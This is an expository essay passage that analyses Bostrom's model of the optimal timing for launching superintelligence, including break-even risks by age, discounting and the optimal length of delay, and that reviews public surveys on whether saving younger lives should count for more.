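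Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who are not yet born. This makes the model much more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but not if AI also lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too. In another example, where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. That result compares launching now with never launching, and Jones notes that waiting may be better if it makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

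In Jones's model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. The young and the old can therefore expect to live the same number of further years, so their ages give them no reason to disagree about how much AI risk to accept.

### Break-even risk at five ages

The five people in the example have reason to disagree. The table gives each person's break-even risk, assuming that a successful launch would bring Bostrom's 1,400 years and that they would otherwise live exactly as long as expected. The last two rows use the totals for the whole group.

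| Age | No discounting | DALY age weights | Discounted at 3% | Discounted at 3%, with DALY age weights | Only years up to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 20 | 96% | 22% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| 30 | 97% | 26% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| 45 | 98% | 37% | 35% | 13% | 0% |
| 65 | 99% | 59% | 59% | 36% | 0% |
| **All five** | **97%** | **27%** | **29%** | **9%** | **0%** |
| **All five, if life after AI is twice as good** | **98%** | **63%** | **64%** | **54%** | **50%** |

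Without discounting, age hardly matters, because the 5-year-old's 70 remaining years and the 65-year-old's 17 are both tiny next to 1,400. Discounting at 3% shrinks the 1,400 years to 32.6. The 5-year-old would then risk 29.3 discounted years for another 3.3, while the 65-year-old would risk only 13.3 and could gain more than 19.

A 20% risk would therefore be a good gamble for the three oldest people and a bad one for the two youngest. At 40%, only the 65-year-old would gain.

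Bostrom's model gives a higher break-even risk at a 3% discount rate, about 44%. He assumes that people with a life expectancy of 40 more years die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. Many would then die soon, while others would live another century, and discounting gives those distant years little weight. But most deaths come in old age, so people can expect to live through more of the next few decades than the model implies. They therefore have more to lose, which makes 44% too high. The example's 29% is slightly too low, because nobody in it dies early.

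Even without discounting, the DALY age weights lower the break-even risk from 97% to 27%. A year at age 100 has a weight of 0.30 and a year at age 200 has a weight of about 0.01, so nearly all of the extra centuries count for almost nothing. The five people would have an average of 64 weighted years ahead of them with AI, compared with 47 without it.

The same weights raised the undiscounted value of preventing a catastrophe by only 5%, because the high and low weights nearly cancelled out. A successful launch mainly adds years beyond the ages people reach now, where the weights only decrease.

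But Murray based the weights on who looks after whom today, and never meant them for people who live for centuries. A healthy 200-year-old could look after others as well as a 30-year-old can. The 9% in the table comes from applying the formula mechanically, and it is a poor guide to how much risk anyone should accept.

If only the years up to 70 count, the break-even risk is zero, because all five people would reach 70 anyway and a launch could only take years away from them. In reality some people die before 70, so the break-even risk is above zero. At today's death rates, a 5-year-old can expect to live roughly 61 of the 65 years before turning 70. At Bostrom's lower death rate, the child could expect to live 63.5 of them, which gives a break-even risk of about 4%.

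If AI made every year of life twice as good, the break-even risk for the five together would be at least 50% under every convention in the table. Someone who gives no value to life after 70 could still accept a large risk in order to live better before then.

How far AI lengthens lives matters less once future years are discounted. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk would be 21% if AI doubled the time each of the five has left, not far below the 29% for 1,400 years.

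### How long to wait

The choice need not be between now and never. If safety research lowers the risk each year, people can wait for a safer launch, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom lets m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which the risk falls. The best moment to launch is when the risk has come down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

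If the risk of an AI catastrophe is above a certain threshold, delaying advanced AI for another year of safety research saves more expected life than is lost to deaths during that year. With an annual death rate of 2.5% and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 19%. The best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

Discounting at 3% a year lengthens the first delay to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries then give people less reason to hurry. If life after AI would be twice as good, the best delay from 20% falls to zero. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Valuing each extra year less makes people more careful, and the delay rises again to 1.1 years.

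Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, when they can study the system itself. He describes developing such a system quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, such a system exists today, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

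The next table applies the formula to each person in the example to show how much the results differ between the young and the old. It assumes a death rate of 1/L for a person with L years left, no discounting, and a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Age | Launch once the risk is down to | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 5.4 years | 14.1 years |
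| 20 | 14% | 3.4 years | 12.1 years |
| 30 | 16% | 2.0 years | 10.7 years |
| 45 | 21% | None | 8.1 years |
| 65 | 35% | None | 3.3 years |

The real conflict is probably sharper, because death rates change with age. The death rate Bostrom assumes after advanced AI is the one healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have, so waiting another year does not add to their risk of death. They can wait until they are older and their death rate has begun to rise, whereas a 65-year-old may not have time to wait.

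Assuming a constant death rate also overstates what the world as a whole would lose by waiting. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population, which is less than a third of the model's 2.5%. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to 6%. If the risk started at 20%, the best delay would be about eleven years instead of eight months, though the ageing of today's population would make it slightly shorter than eleven years. The correction is smaller if life after AI would be much better. If years after AI were twice as good and the discount rate were 3%, the best delay with a starting risk of 20% would be a little over two years instead of none.

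People care about relatives of other ages, which might reduce the conflict. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. He also worries that the people deciding when to launch might always be neither very old nor very ill. Such people would want to wait for decades, after which a new group in the same position might want to wait again.

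### Who is worse off, the young or the old?

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives priority to the worse off, generally favours an earlier launch of advanced AI, because people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because they die younger. This weakens the argument that poor countries' younger populations favour waiting.

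It is less obvious whether young or old people are worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of ranking people by lifespan. To show how much the choice matters, the table's last column weights each person in the example in inverse proportion to the quantity used for the ranking, so someone with half as many years left gets twice the weight. The full-cup row instead counts only the years up to 70. A higher break-even risk favours an earlier launch.

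| What makes someone better off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best launch date, according to Bostrom | Break-even risk for the five at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | Nobody | – | 29% |
| More years left | The old | Earlier | 38% |
| More years already lived | The young | Later | 17% |
| A longer total lifespan | Mostly the old, in rich countries | Earlier | 28% |
| Reaching about 70 (full cup) | The young | Much later | 0% |

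Bostrom rejects the idea that people are better off simply because they have already lived longer. He considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim. If anything, he thinks the 20-year-old does, because they have fewer years left. The case is persuasive because both people would have the same total lifespan with or without the drug, so only the years already lived could favour the child.

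Bostrom thinks total lifespan better explains why people sometimes want to favour the young. But it need not favour them if medicine keeps improving. Today's children in rich countries will then live longer than people who are now 80, so they count as better off and their interests get less weight. Many infants in poor countries die, however, and he does not try to work out the overall effect.

In the five-person example, total lifespan has a slight effect in the opposite direction. The 65-year-old can expect to reach 82 and the 5-year-old only 75, because the example assumes no medical progress. The child therefore gets a little more weight, but total lifespans are so similar that the break-even risk falls only from 29% to 28%.

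### Is the cup full at seventy?

The full-cup view changes the answer most. Bostrom compares a person to a cup that is full after about seventy years of life, so that further years add little. This view concerns what extra years are worth to the person who lives them, whereas the fair innings of Harris and Williams concerns what people are owed relative to one another. If everyone lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match, but the cup would still be full at about seventy.

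On this view, a successful launch is worth less because the extra centuries of life add little value. The young also have more to lose, since a failed launch would stop them from reaching 70, while people over 70 have little at stake either way. Giving priority to people who might not reach 70 further strengthens the case for waiting.

Bostrom believes the view confuses age with the things that usually come with it. Old people today are often ill, lonely or in pain, and have little to look forward to. More years like that may not appeal to them, but AI medicine would supposedly restore their health and keep their friends alive too. He also cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People answering on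 the patients' behalf expected them to give up more.

This is good evidence against the view that more years have no value after 70, because people in poor health who were already past that age wanted to keep nearly all the time they had. Older Americans' spending on medical care also suggests that they value more years, although Ketcham and colleagues' estimate of about $70,000 per year of life is low. But we can't infer from either finding what a 300th year would be worth. A healthy person might eventually run out of things they want to do, or care less about a future self who remembers nothing of the present. Bostrom's point about illness does not resolve these doubts.

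For a decision about AI, though, the cup's exact size matters more than whether it has a limit. If it held 150 years, the break-even risk for the five would be 60% without discounting. With discounting at 3%, it would be 26%, close to the 29% for a cup with no limit. Someone who discounts at 3% therefore doesn't need to know what life is like at 300. Most of the gain comes from the years between about 75 and 150, and the evidence from the over-80s covers the start of that range.

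The full-cup view's implications also depend on how little the years after 70 are worth. If each is worth a tenth of an earlier year, the undiscounted break-even risk is 78%, because 1,300 later years are worth as much as 130 earlier ones. If each is worth a hundredth, the risk is 26%. With a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk is about 3% even if each later year is worth a tenth. So a strict full-cup view would rule out almost any gamble made purely for longer life, while a mild one would rule out very few unless the person also discounts the future.

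### What about everyone else's future?

Bostrom posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, where readers raised several objections. One pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 more years for the rest. The reader thought almost everyone would find the certain deaths horrific. Bostrom accepts the equivalence in a footnote, where he suggests treating the risk as the expected share of people killed. Yet to anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival, the 97% chance that everyone dies is worse, because if 3% were certain to survive, they could have children and rebuild.

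Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only what would raise life expectancy, and that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Killing some and sparing others would also leave people with very unequal lives.

These points are fair, but they don't fully answer the objection. The reader replied that the more elaborate models also lead to launching at high risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the undiscounted timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own model, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people would see the two differently, which could justify a lower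 limit on risk.

Other critics object that Bostrom's paper leaves out people's concern for those who come after them. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

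In replies to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but as one part of a more complex ethics that is worth studying separately. He agreed that people's concern for their children favours waiting, but noted that concern for their parents favours moving sooner. He also agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needs its own analysis, which he had left out. When a reader complained that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants, he answered that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

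That defence is reasonable for a philosophy paper, but it means nobody should take the launch dates as advice. One reader reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried. So even mild concern for the future can matter more than most of the age conventions.

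Another reader doubted that people care so much about future generations. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants who were given the plainest version of the question did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. But many parents today would accept some risk to their own longevity to keep their children safe, whatever they think about people in the distant future.

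### Could waiting achieve more?

The best launch date also depends on how quickly delay reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Suppose the risk starts at 50% in Bostrom's undiscounted model. If it falls by only 1% a year, launching at once is best because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of about 19% at launch. If it falls by 50% a year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, and the remaining risk is 3.4%. Someone who thinks Bostrom underestimates how much safety research reduces risk might therefore want a longer or shorter delay, but would want a much safer launch either way.

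Some readers thought Bostrom neglected other ways to save the people now dying. Medicine might slow ageing without superintelligence, or future doctors might revive people whose bodies or brains had been preserved at very low temperatures. If either worked, people alive today could wait for safer AI without giving up their chance of a very long life. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer delay, but said longevity research had been slow and few people choose to be preserved.

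He also modelled a case in which the death rate suddenly falls to its post-AI level before the launch. If a capable system exists today and the risk starts at 50%, this fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate. At a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is almost 15 years.

Waiting is also dangerous. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill many of the people hoping for a safer launch, and a badly designed pause might push AI development into secret military programmes. Bostrom said that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

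## Do people want young lives to count for more?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have asked members of the public which of two groups they would save if they could not save both. On average, people favour the young, but the strength of the preference varies widely across studies. In one study, saving one 30-year-old counted for as much as saving 41 people aged 70. In others, most people wanted age to make no difference.

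### How many 60-year-olds equal one 20-year-old?

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked Americans by telephone to choose between two hypothetical medical programmes, with enough money for only one. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds. The other would save between 100 and 6,000 people, depending on the respondent, from diseases that kill 60-year-olds. Other respondents got the same question about 30-year-olds or 40-year-olds.

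The median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old to be as valuable as saving seven or eight 60-year-olds (the paper gives both figures). For a 30-year-old the number was eleven, and for a 40-year-old it was seven. Counting life-years would give much smaller numbers, since a 20-year-old has only about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old. When the choice was between saving 200 people aged 40 and 6,000 people aged 60, 40% of respondents chose the younger group, although this would save 7,600 years of life instead of 120,000.

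The figure of 41 comes from Johannesson and Johansson (1997), *Is the valuation of a QALY gained independent of age?* The Swedish economists Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson report it in *Are Some Lives More Valuable?* (2003). They suspected that such extreme ratios came from the way the earlier researchers had asked their questions. They posted a questionnaire to 2,500 Swedes aged 18 to 65 and analysed 1,382 replies. Each respondent chose seven times between road-safety projects that would save one to ten people in a given age group, either drivers or pedestrians.

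The Swedes favoured the young much less strongly. Respondents under 57 valued saving a 30-year-old pedestrian 2.2 times as highly as saving a 70-year-old driver, and older respondents 2.9 times as highly. People valued drivers 17% to 31% less than pedestrians of the same age, which explains part of the preference for the 30-year-old. Overall, the answers were close to those of someone who counted life-years and discounted them at a few percent a year.

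| Study | Ages compared | Older people who equal one younger person | Ratio of years left (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | 20 and 60 | 7 or 8 | 3 |
| Cropper and colleagues | 30 and 60 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Cropper and colleagues | 40 and 60 | 7 | 2 |
| Johannesson and Johansson | 30 and 70 | 41 | 3.5 |
| Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson | 30 (pedestrian) and 70 (driver) | 2.2 to 2.9 | 3.5 |

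Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson suggest two reasons for the difference. Someone who gets a single question may use it to express the belief that the young should come first, whatever the numbers. And when a question doesn't name the disease, people may imagine cancer at 30 but a natural death at 70. The first reason applies less to Cropper's survey, which included a follow-up question with different numbers. The numbers offered may also influence the answers. The choices in the Swedish survey traded at most ten lives for one, whereas those in Cropper's went up to 30 for one.

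### Health care

Surveys about health care usually find a weaker preference for the young, and many respondents reject choosing by age. For *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*, Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,098 Australians aged 16 and over in 2023. Respondents chose between treating 100 young patients, aged from one month to 24 years, and 100 adults aged 40 or 55. Both groups would gain the same benefit, such as two more years of life or relief from pain. The researchers then changed the size of the preferred group until the respondent found the two options about equally good.

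On average, a gain for someone aged 4 to 24 counted for 1 to 1.3 times as much as the same gain for an adult, but people disagreed widely. When the gain was two years of life and respondents could decline to choose, 45% preferred the younger group, 28% preferred the older one and 27% had no preference. A few people on each side would rather treat one patient from their favoured group than 100 from the other.

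The same people gave different answers when asked about priorities in general. For care that extends life, 55% said priority should be the same at every age, 33% favoured children and 12% favoured adults. More than 46% of the numerical choices conflicted with the respondent's answer to the matching general question.

This pattern is common. Peasgood, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review of the Relative Social Value of Child and Adult Health*, collected 88 studies and found 42 results that favoured children and 12 that favoured adults. The rest showed equal priority, or mixed or unclear views. The share of results favouring children depended on the method:

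| Method | Share of results that favour children |
|---|---|
| What people would pay | 82% |
| How many patients of one age equal a number of another | 71% |
| Choices between options that differ in several ways | 63% |
| Opinion surveys | 20% |

The results also depended on whose point of view respondents took. Seven of nine results favoured children when people answered for themselves or their families, 30 of 51 when they imagined being the decision-maker, and only 5 of 15 when they answered as citizens. Parents' willingness to pay to protect their own child doesn't show that they think a stranger's child should come before an adult stranger.

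The health economist Erik Nord had noticed the gap between opinion surveys and numerical choices years earlier. One of his explanations is that concrete numbers make people think harder about the consequences. Another is that numbers distract people from the principle that everybody is equally entitled to treatment. The first explanation is a reason to base policy on the numerical choices, and the second is a reason to base it on the opinion surveys.

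People are also less willing to choose between patients when they can opt for a lottery or give no answer. A German survey, *Age as a Criterion for Setting Priorities in Health Care?*, asked which of two patients with a life-threatening illness should be treated first, when one was 30 years older than the other. Only 26.5% chose the younger patient, 18.7% chose the older one, and 20.5% wanted a lottery. The remaining third said they didn't know or refused to answer.

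### Whom should the car spare?

The largest study of the question, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), analysed 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine things, including the number of people in each group, their ages, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

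Age had one of the three largest effects, along with the number of lives and whether the victims were human. Visitors spared the younger characters about three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than they spared the older ones. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, about 90% of participants in a driving simulator steered away from a child and into an adult or an elderly person, and 72% spared an adult over an elderly person.

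The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a group of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence. It also tended to be weaker in collectivist cultures. Awad and colleagues link this to respect for older members of the community. The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries' populations, but the country groups matched cultural divisions found in other research.

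One reason for the stronger results is that a child killed by the car loses perhaps 70 years of life and an old person perhaps ten, whereas the Australian patients all stood to gain the same few years. Another is that visitors to the website had to pick a side. Half the respondents to the Australian survey also had to choose, and forcing a choice made people considerably more likely to favour one age group over the other.

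### What are people responding to?

The number of years people have left explains only part of the preference for saving the young. Cropper's respondents treated 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds almost identically, although 20-year-olds have 50% more years left to live. Savulescu, who suggested 80 as a modern fair innings, reports that people in research he did with colleagues strongly preferred to save the young even when young and old would live equally long afterwards.

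The fair-innings argument fits some of the evidence. In the Australian survey, 79% agreed that children "have not yet had a chance to lead a full life", the highest share for any reason listed. But Harris's threshold of 70 would give 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds an equal claim, which is very far from a ratio of one to seven or eight. His vaguer rule about patients clearly nearing old age fits better, since it would put both 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds ahead of many 60-year-olds without ranking the two younger groups against each other.

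People care about social roles too. For *A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value of health gains* (2025), De Silva, Bailey and colleagues interviewed 41 Australians while they answered the survey. Parents often stressed that adults have children to look after, whereas adolescents tended to put younger people first. Cropper's results also suggest a peak in early adulthood, at age 28, close to the peak of 25 in the DALY's age weights. But the evidence is weak, because the question about 30-year-olds went only to people around Washington, D.C., while the questions about 20- and 40-year-olds went to a national sample. Graduates favoured the young more strongly than other people did, so a difference in education between the samples could account for some of the apparent peak.

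Results for infants conflict. The baby was among the four characters that visitors to the Moral Machine website spared most often. But respondents to the Australian survey gave less weight to two or five more years of life for a one-month-old or a two-year-old than for an adult. The review found nine results that favoured older children over younger ones, six that favoured younger ones and five that were mixed.

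The Australians' reasons help explain this. Some thought that very young children were too unaware to benefit much from the extra time. Others didn't want parents to have to live knowing that their child would soon die. These reasons suggest that two extra years are worth less to a baby than to a 40-year-old, but they have little bearing on a baby who would otherwise have lived to 75. Peasgood and colleagues argue that a fair-innings view should put the youngest first, and conclude that it has little support. That seems too strong, since a child who dies at 4 instead of 2 still comes nowhere near a fair innings.

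### Should policy follow the majority?

Even if most people want young lives to count for more, that doesn't settle whether a government should give them more weight. Visitors to the Moral Machine website also tended to spare executives over homeless people, though less strongly than they favored the young. Few people would want an official analysis to value an executive's life more highly, so anyone who wants to use the public's age preferences has to explain why those preferences deserve more respect than the preference for executives. One possible explanation is Brock's point that everyone passes through every age. However, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features, including age, in 2017.

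Savulescu uses two moral theories to support favouring the young. Utilitarians would save the young because they have longer to live. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be, and Savulescu argues that people in that position would rather give a ventilator to a 20-year-old with 60 years left than to a 60-year-old with 20. Both arguments rely on the number of years left, so they don't support the part of the public's preference for the young that remains when the years left are equal.

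Officials may already favour children informally. Li, Mortimer and colleagues, in *Social value of a childhood QALY* (2026), studied 19 years of Australian decisions about which medicines to subsidise. They found that decision-makers valued health gains in children more highly, even after allowing for how severe and how rare the condition was. No such agency openly gives children's health gains a higher weight.

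The surveys are also hard to use in practice because they don't agree on a number. A government that adopted Cropper's ratio would value a young adult's life at seven or eight times an older person's, while one that adopted the Australian results would value them almost equally. Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson think policymakers should know about their figures, but don't recommend using them directly in policy.

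### From rationing to a disaster that kills everyone

In all these surveys, people choose between groups, so the results are ratios. A ratio can't show how much saving both groups at once is worth.

Suppose the five people in the example count as Cropper's respondents suggested. The 65-year-old counts as 1, the 45-year-old as 7, the 30-year-old as 11 and the 20-year-old as 8. The survey didn't ask about children, so suppose the 5-year-old also counts as 8. Together the five count as much as 35 people aged 65. If $10 million is the 30-year-old's VSL, the catastrophe costs $32 million. If $10 million is instead the 45-year-old's VSL, the cost is $50 million, and if it is the 65-year-old's, the cost is $350 million. The survey gives no reason to prefer any of these starting points.

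The Australian results have a similar problem, though it affects the estimate less. If each year lived between the ages of 5 and 25 counts as 1.3 ordinary years, the five people lose about 232 years instead of 224, an increase of 3%. If the higher weight applies to *all* the remaining years of anyone now under 25, they lose about 262, an increase of 17%. The survey can't show which reading is right because it never offered anyone more than five extra years.

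The ratios are more useful for comparing a catastrophe with other dangers. By Cropper's ratios, a programme for 65-year-olds would have to prevent 35 deaths to match saving all five people, compared with 13.2 if we count life-years. A programme for 5-year-olds would have to prevent 4.4, but that figure depends entirely on the guess about how much the child counts.

Some of the reasons people give would also not apply to preventing extinction. Three-quarters of the Australians agreed that it is very hard on parents to see their children suffer, and two-thirds agreed that adults might be parents who need time with their children. These reasons are partly about the people left behind, and that part, like Murray's reasons for age weights, wouldn't apply if everyone died. Nearly two-thirds worried that older people might lose access to health care if people were treated differently by age. That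 worry doesn't arise when the same measure protects everyone.

Savulescu's contractualist test also gives a different result in this case. Someone who might turn out to be any of the five people would lose an average of 44.8 years in a catastrophe, so they would have a strong reason to want protection but no need to decide whose life should come first.

### Do older people answer differently?

Older people mostly don't favour the old, which they would do if they simply wanted what was best for themselves. In Cropper's survey, the respondent's age made no difference to how many 60-year-olds they would trade for a younger person. Age also had no sizable effect on the choices of the 490,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website who gave their details. In *Reference‐dependent age weighting of quality‐adjusted life years*, older respondents gave slightly *more* weight to treating 20-year-olds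 when the condition was severe.

The Australian survey did find a difference between age groups. For life-extending care, 44% of people aged 16 to 24 would give children priority, compared with 24% of those aged 75 and over. But the older respondents differed mainly in being more likely to want equal treatment, which is a fairly mild form of self-interest. Parents of children aged 18 or under were also more likely to favour children, at 41% compared with about 30% of everyone else.

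Respondents to Cropper's surveys also chose between a pollution programme that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later, which is closer to Bostrom's question of when to launch advanced AI. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving 2.3 people in five years, or six people in 25 years.

Here, older respondents did discount future lives more. For delays of up to ten years, each extra decade of age added about one percentage point to the yearly discount rate. A 65-year-old's rate would be about 4.5 points higher than a 20-year-old's, compared with a median rate of 16.8% over five years. Older people were also less willing to wait for a lottery prize. Someone with fewer years left has a selfish reason to want both the prize and the lifesaving sooner. Yet of the people in the national survey who always chose to save lives now, only 7% explained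 that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. More said it is best to live one day at a time, or that better technology would save people in the future anyway.

This agrees in direction with the prediction that older people gain most from launching AI quickly, but the pollution question is much simpler. The prediction also assumes that people of every age expect a successful launch to let them live for centuries. A 65-year-old who doubts that would gain little from a faster launch and could still lose 17 years of life.

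Polls about AI could depart from the prediction for other reasons. Grandparents may answer with their grandchildren in mind, and people may say what they think is right for the country instead of what would lengthen their own lives. The young and the old may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Testing the prediction properly would require asking people when they want AI launched, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how many years they expect AI to add to their lives.
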